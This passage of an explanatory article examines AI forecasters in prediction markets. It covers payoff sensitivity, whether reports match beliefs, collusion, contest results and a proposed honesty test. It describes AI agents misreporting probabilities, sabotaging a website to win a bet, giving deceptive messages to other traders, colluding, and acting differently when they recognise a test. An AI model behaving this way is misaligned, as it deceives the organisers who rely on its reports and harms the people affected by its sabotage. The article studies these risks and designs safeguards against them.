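The operator also chooses how much risk the model should take. In pilot simulations for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), traders running on GPT-5.2 rarely entered the market if their prompts gave them a low tolerance for risk. An organiser who can't see the prompt can't tell whether a forecaster stayed out because it was cautious or because it had no useful information.

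### Payoffs described in a prompt

Telling a model what it stands to gain or lose may have little effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. On difficult exam questions, the models almost never declined, and their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty.

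Newer models follow stated payoffs more closely. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) described the same decision in terms of a probability threshold, penalties for two kinds of error, and a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show as examples, came closest to applying the correct threshold in each case. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

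A model that bets sensibly may still not be maximising its expected payoff. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave three models a million units of fictional money to bet on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 units were right 168 times out of 170, while bets of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time. Overall accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, a small difference that could be due to chance.

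The bets paid even odds, with a limit of 100,000 units each. A risk-neutral bettor would have staked the maximum, or nearly, on at least its ten surest predictions in every round, making at least 360 large bets over the nine runs of four rounds each. The models made only 170 bets of 40,000 units or more. The size of their bets revealed their confidence partly because the models did not follow the strategy that the theorems assume.

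Naming the scoring rule may not change the report either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical probabilities that models gave with and without being told that they would be judged by squared error. Telling them changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the same prompt did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's substantially more. An organiser can easily run this check, but a model whose reports don't change may be honest out of habit or may be ignoring the payoff.

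### Whether the report is the model's belief

An organiser can check whether a model's reports agree with its decisions, though it can't observe the model's beliefs. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. If the diagnosis helps predict the patient's true condition even after accounting for the reported probability, the report left out information that influenced the diagnosis.

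Smolin and Wilder found that adding the decision reduced prediction error for every combination of model and medical task they tested. The average reduction was about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power the researchers could get from all of a model's other answers, so a strong model's report usually reflects most of what guides its decisions.

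These tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, because a capable agent could make its decisions match its false reports. Poor accuracy doesn't prove dishonesty either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that all the models it tested on prediction-market questions were overconfident, but they may have honestly reported mistaken beliefs. Ye and colleagues separate a forecaster's error into an *information gap*, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, caused by a report that doesn't match the evidence it did find. Only the reporting gap could indicate deliberate misreporting, but poor reasoning may also cause it.

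Honest probabilities on questions that will be checked are easier to get than honesty in general. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs about facts that its developers can't observe. During training, an honest system and one that predicts what the evaluator will accept can give the same answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no other way to favour the honest system may produce the one that predicts the evaluator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training.

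This result is consistent with the theory of wagering pools. A pool collects probabilities and pays according to an outcome that the organiser eventually observes, whereas Friedl and colleagues want a system to be honest even when nobody will reward it for a particular answer. A good record in a pool is therefore weak evidence that a model's unscored statements, including its explanations of its forecasts, are honest.

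The distinction also matters when the organiser may misjudge the outcome. Suppose a program has an 80% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a reviewer would find such a flaw half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the pool pays according to the reviewer's verdict, the most profitable report is 40%. That is an honest forecast of the verdict, but the organiser wanted the probability of a flaw. The reviewer could instead inspect a random sample of programs much more thoroughly, and the organiser could pay only for forecasts about those programs.

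### Forecasters that can change the outcome

A stake can reward a forecaster for causing the event. Suppose everyone in a weighted-score pool of 100 dollars believes that a website has a 5% chance of going offline this week. One AI agent has staked 10 dollars. If it reports 0.05 like everyone else, it makes nothing. If it reports 1 and then takes the site offline, its score is 1, the others score 0.0975, and its profit is

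10 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.0975) = 8.12 dollars

An agent that plans to cause the event it is forecasting can report its probability honestly, so incentive compatibility offers no protection. Under weighted scoring, a forecaster can't win more than its stake, so the organiser can limit each operator's total stake to less than the cost of causing the event. This won't help if the operator has bets elsewhere. The organiser can also exclude operators with access to the systems or people involved, and avoid questions whose outcome a single participant could easily determine.

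A forecast can also affect the outcome when somebody acts on it, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two plans has the higher reported chance of success. The forecaster believes that plan A has a 60% chance and plan B a 10% chance. If it reports these honestly, the company chooses A, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.76 (higher is better here). If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster expects 0.91. The false report about A doesn't lower its score because the company never carries out that plan.

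*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies scoring rules for conditional forecasts, which give a separate prediction for each possible action. The payment depends on the whole forecast, the action taken and the outcome. As the example shows, applying an ordinary proper score to the chosen action isn't enough if the forecast influences the choice.

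One remedy is to choose the plan partly at random. The company could follow the recommended plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10%, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the plan it used. The expected payment is then the sum of the expected scores for both plans, whichever one the forecaster recommends, so honesty is optimal for each. But the company has to follow the less promising plan one time in ten, and the score on those occasions is multiplied by ten. If the forecast doesn't need to guide a decision, the organiser can keep it secret until nobody can change the outcome.

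### Evidence of coordination between agents

AI forecasters can make the same mistakes without colluding. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports simulated markets in which ten language-model agents were unusually likely to all be right or all be wrong on the same question. If each agent had been wrong independently 44% of the time, all ten would have been wrong on only about one question in 3,700. An organiser looking for collusion therefore has to compare similar agents with and without the ability to communicate.

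Language models hold back information from each other. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 small prediction markets, each with three AI traders who knew different parts of the answer. In 99% of the markets, the traders' public messages contained less information than their private notes. Telling the traders to act strategically made no difference, but telling them what had happened in earlier markets made their messages more deceptive.

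The traders were more truthful in the third, sixth and ninth rounds, even in markets that always lasted nine rounds. Galanis concludes that they were imitating how people behave near the end of a game rather than planning ahead. Agents that learn from their payoffs may be more dangerous. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading programs using reinforcement learning colluded.

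These experiments show that an organiser shouldn't assume separate agents will act independently. None of them tested whether language models would agree on false probabilities to collect a coalition's sure profit.

### What live contests measure

AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily improve an average.

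Bots also do well in contests open to everyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places.

Metaculus's time-averaged scoring rewards early forecasts. It compares each forecast with those of other participants and averages the result over the time the question is open, counting any time before a forecaster's first forecast as zero. A forecaster that would be 20 points ahead throughout gets 20 points if it enters immediately and 10 if it enters halfway through. A forecaster that expects to be behind at first does better by waiting. Forecasters can revise without losing credit for earlier forecasts, as in the pool described above that scores each report for the time it stood.

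Trading results are harder to interpret because they also depend on fees, prices and bet sizes. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed data from four events on the prediction market Kalshi. An agent using the small model gpt-4.1-nano started each event with $1,000 and lost a total of $111. An agent that traded at random lost $5, mainly because it traded much less, and a simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average made $67. We can infer little about current systems from these results, because the test covered only four events and one small, old model.

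*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over 104 matches. The models made similar forecasts and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in how carefully they bet. A startup founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned 35 dollars into 2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to report their results.

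These contests measure accuracy or profit. They can't show whether a forecaster reported its belief, because nobody knows what that belief should have been.

### A test before the pool opens

An organiser can create questions for which it knows the correct belief, then give forecasters chances to profit from dishonesty. The procedure proposed below is based on the payout formulas and experiments above. It should use each operator's complete system, with real payments and enough practice rounds for the system to learn from them.

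1. **Set known beliefs.** A computer picks yes or no with equal probability and gives each agent clues that are independently right 80% of the time. One clue for yes makes the correct probability 0.80, and two make it 0.94.
2. **Measure ordinary error.** Pay a fixed fee and record the average gap between the report and the correct probability. With nothing to gain from lying, this gap mostly reflects mistakes.
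3. **Check that payoffs matter.** Pay one dollar per point of Brier score, plus a bonus of 10 cents times the report. The bonus makes it profitable to raise every report by 5 percentage points, up to the maximum of 1. A system that doesn't respond may still be honest, but the payout rule isn't what makes it so.
4. **Offer extra accounts.** Let agents open them under weighted scoring, where splitting a stake gains nothing, and under the equal-stake rule, where an agent with an advantage can gain by adding accounts. Count how many accounts they open under each rule.
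5. **Make collusion possible.** Give pairs of agents conflicting clues and put them in a weighted-score pool with at least one outsider. Let half the pairs exchange messages, telling them not to reveal their clues, and check whether their reports move closer together. The ban matters because honest agents that shared clues would also converge.
6. **Make waiting possible.** Show reports as they arrive in half the pools and seal them in the rest. Compare when agents enter and whether early reports move away from the correct probability.
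7. **Compare the gaps.** For each temptation, subtract the average gap without it from the average gap with it. Keep increases and decreases separate so that they don't cancel out. If an agent's reports vary by about 5 percentage points between repeats, 100 runs of each kind will measure the difference to within about 1.4 points.

The organiser should repeat the test whenever an operator changes its model or prompt. It should also mix some test questions with real ones, in case a system behaves differently when it recognises a test.
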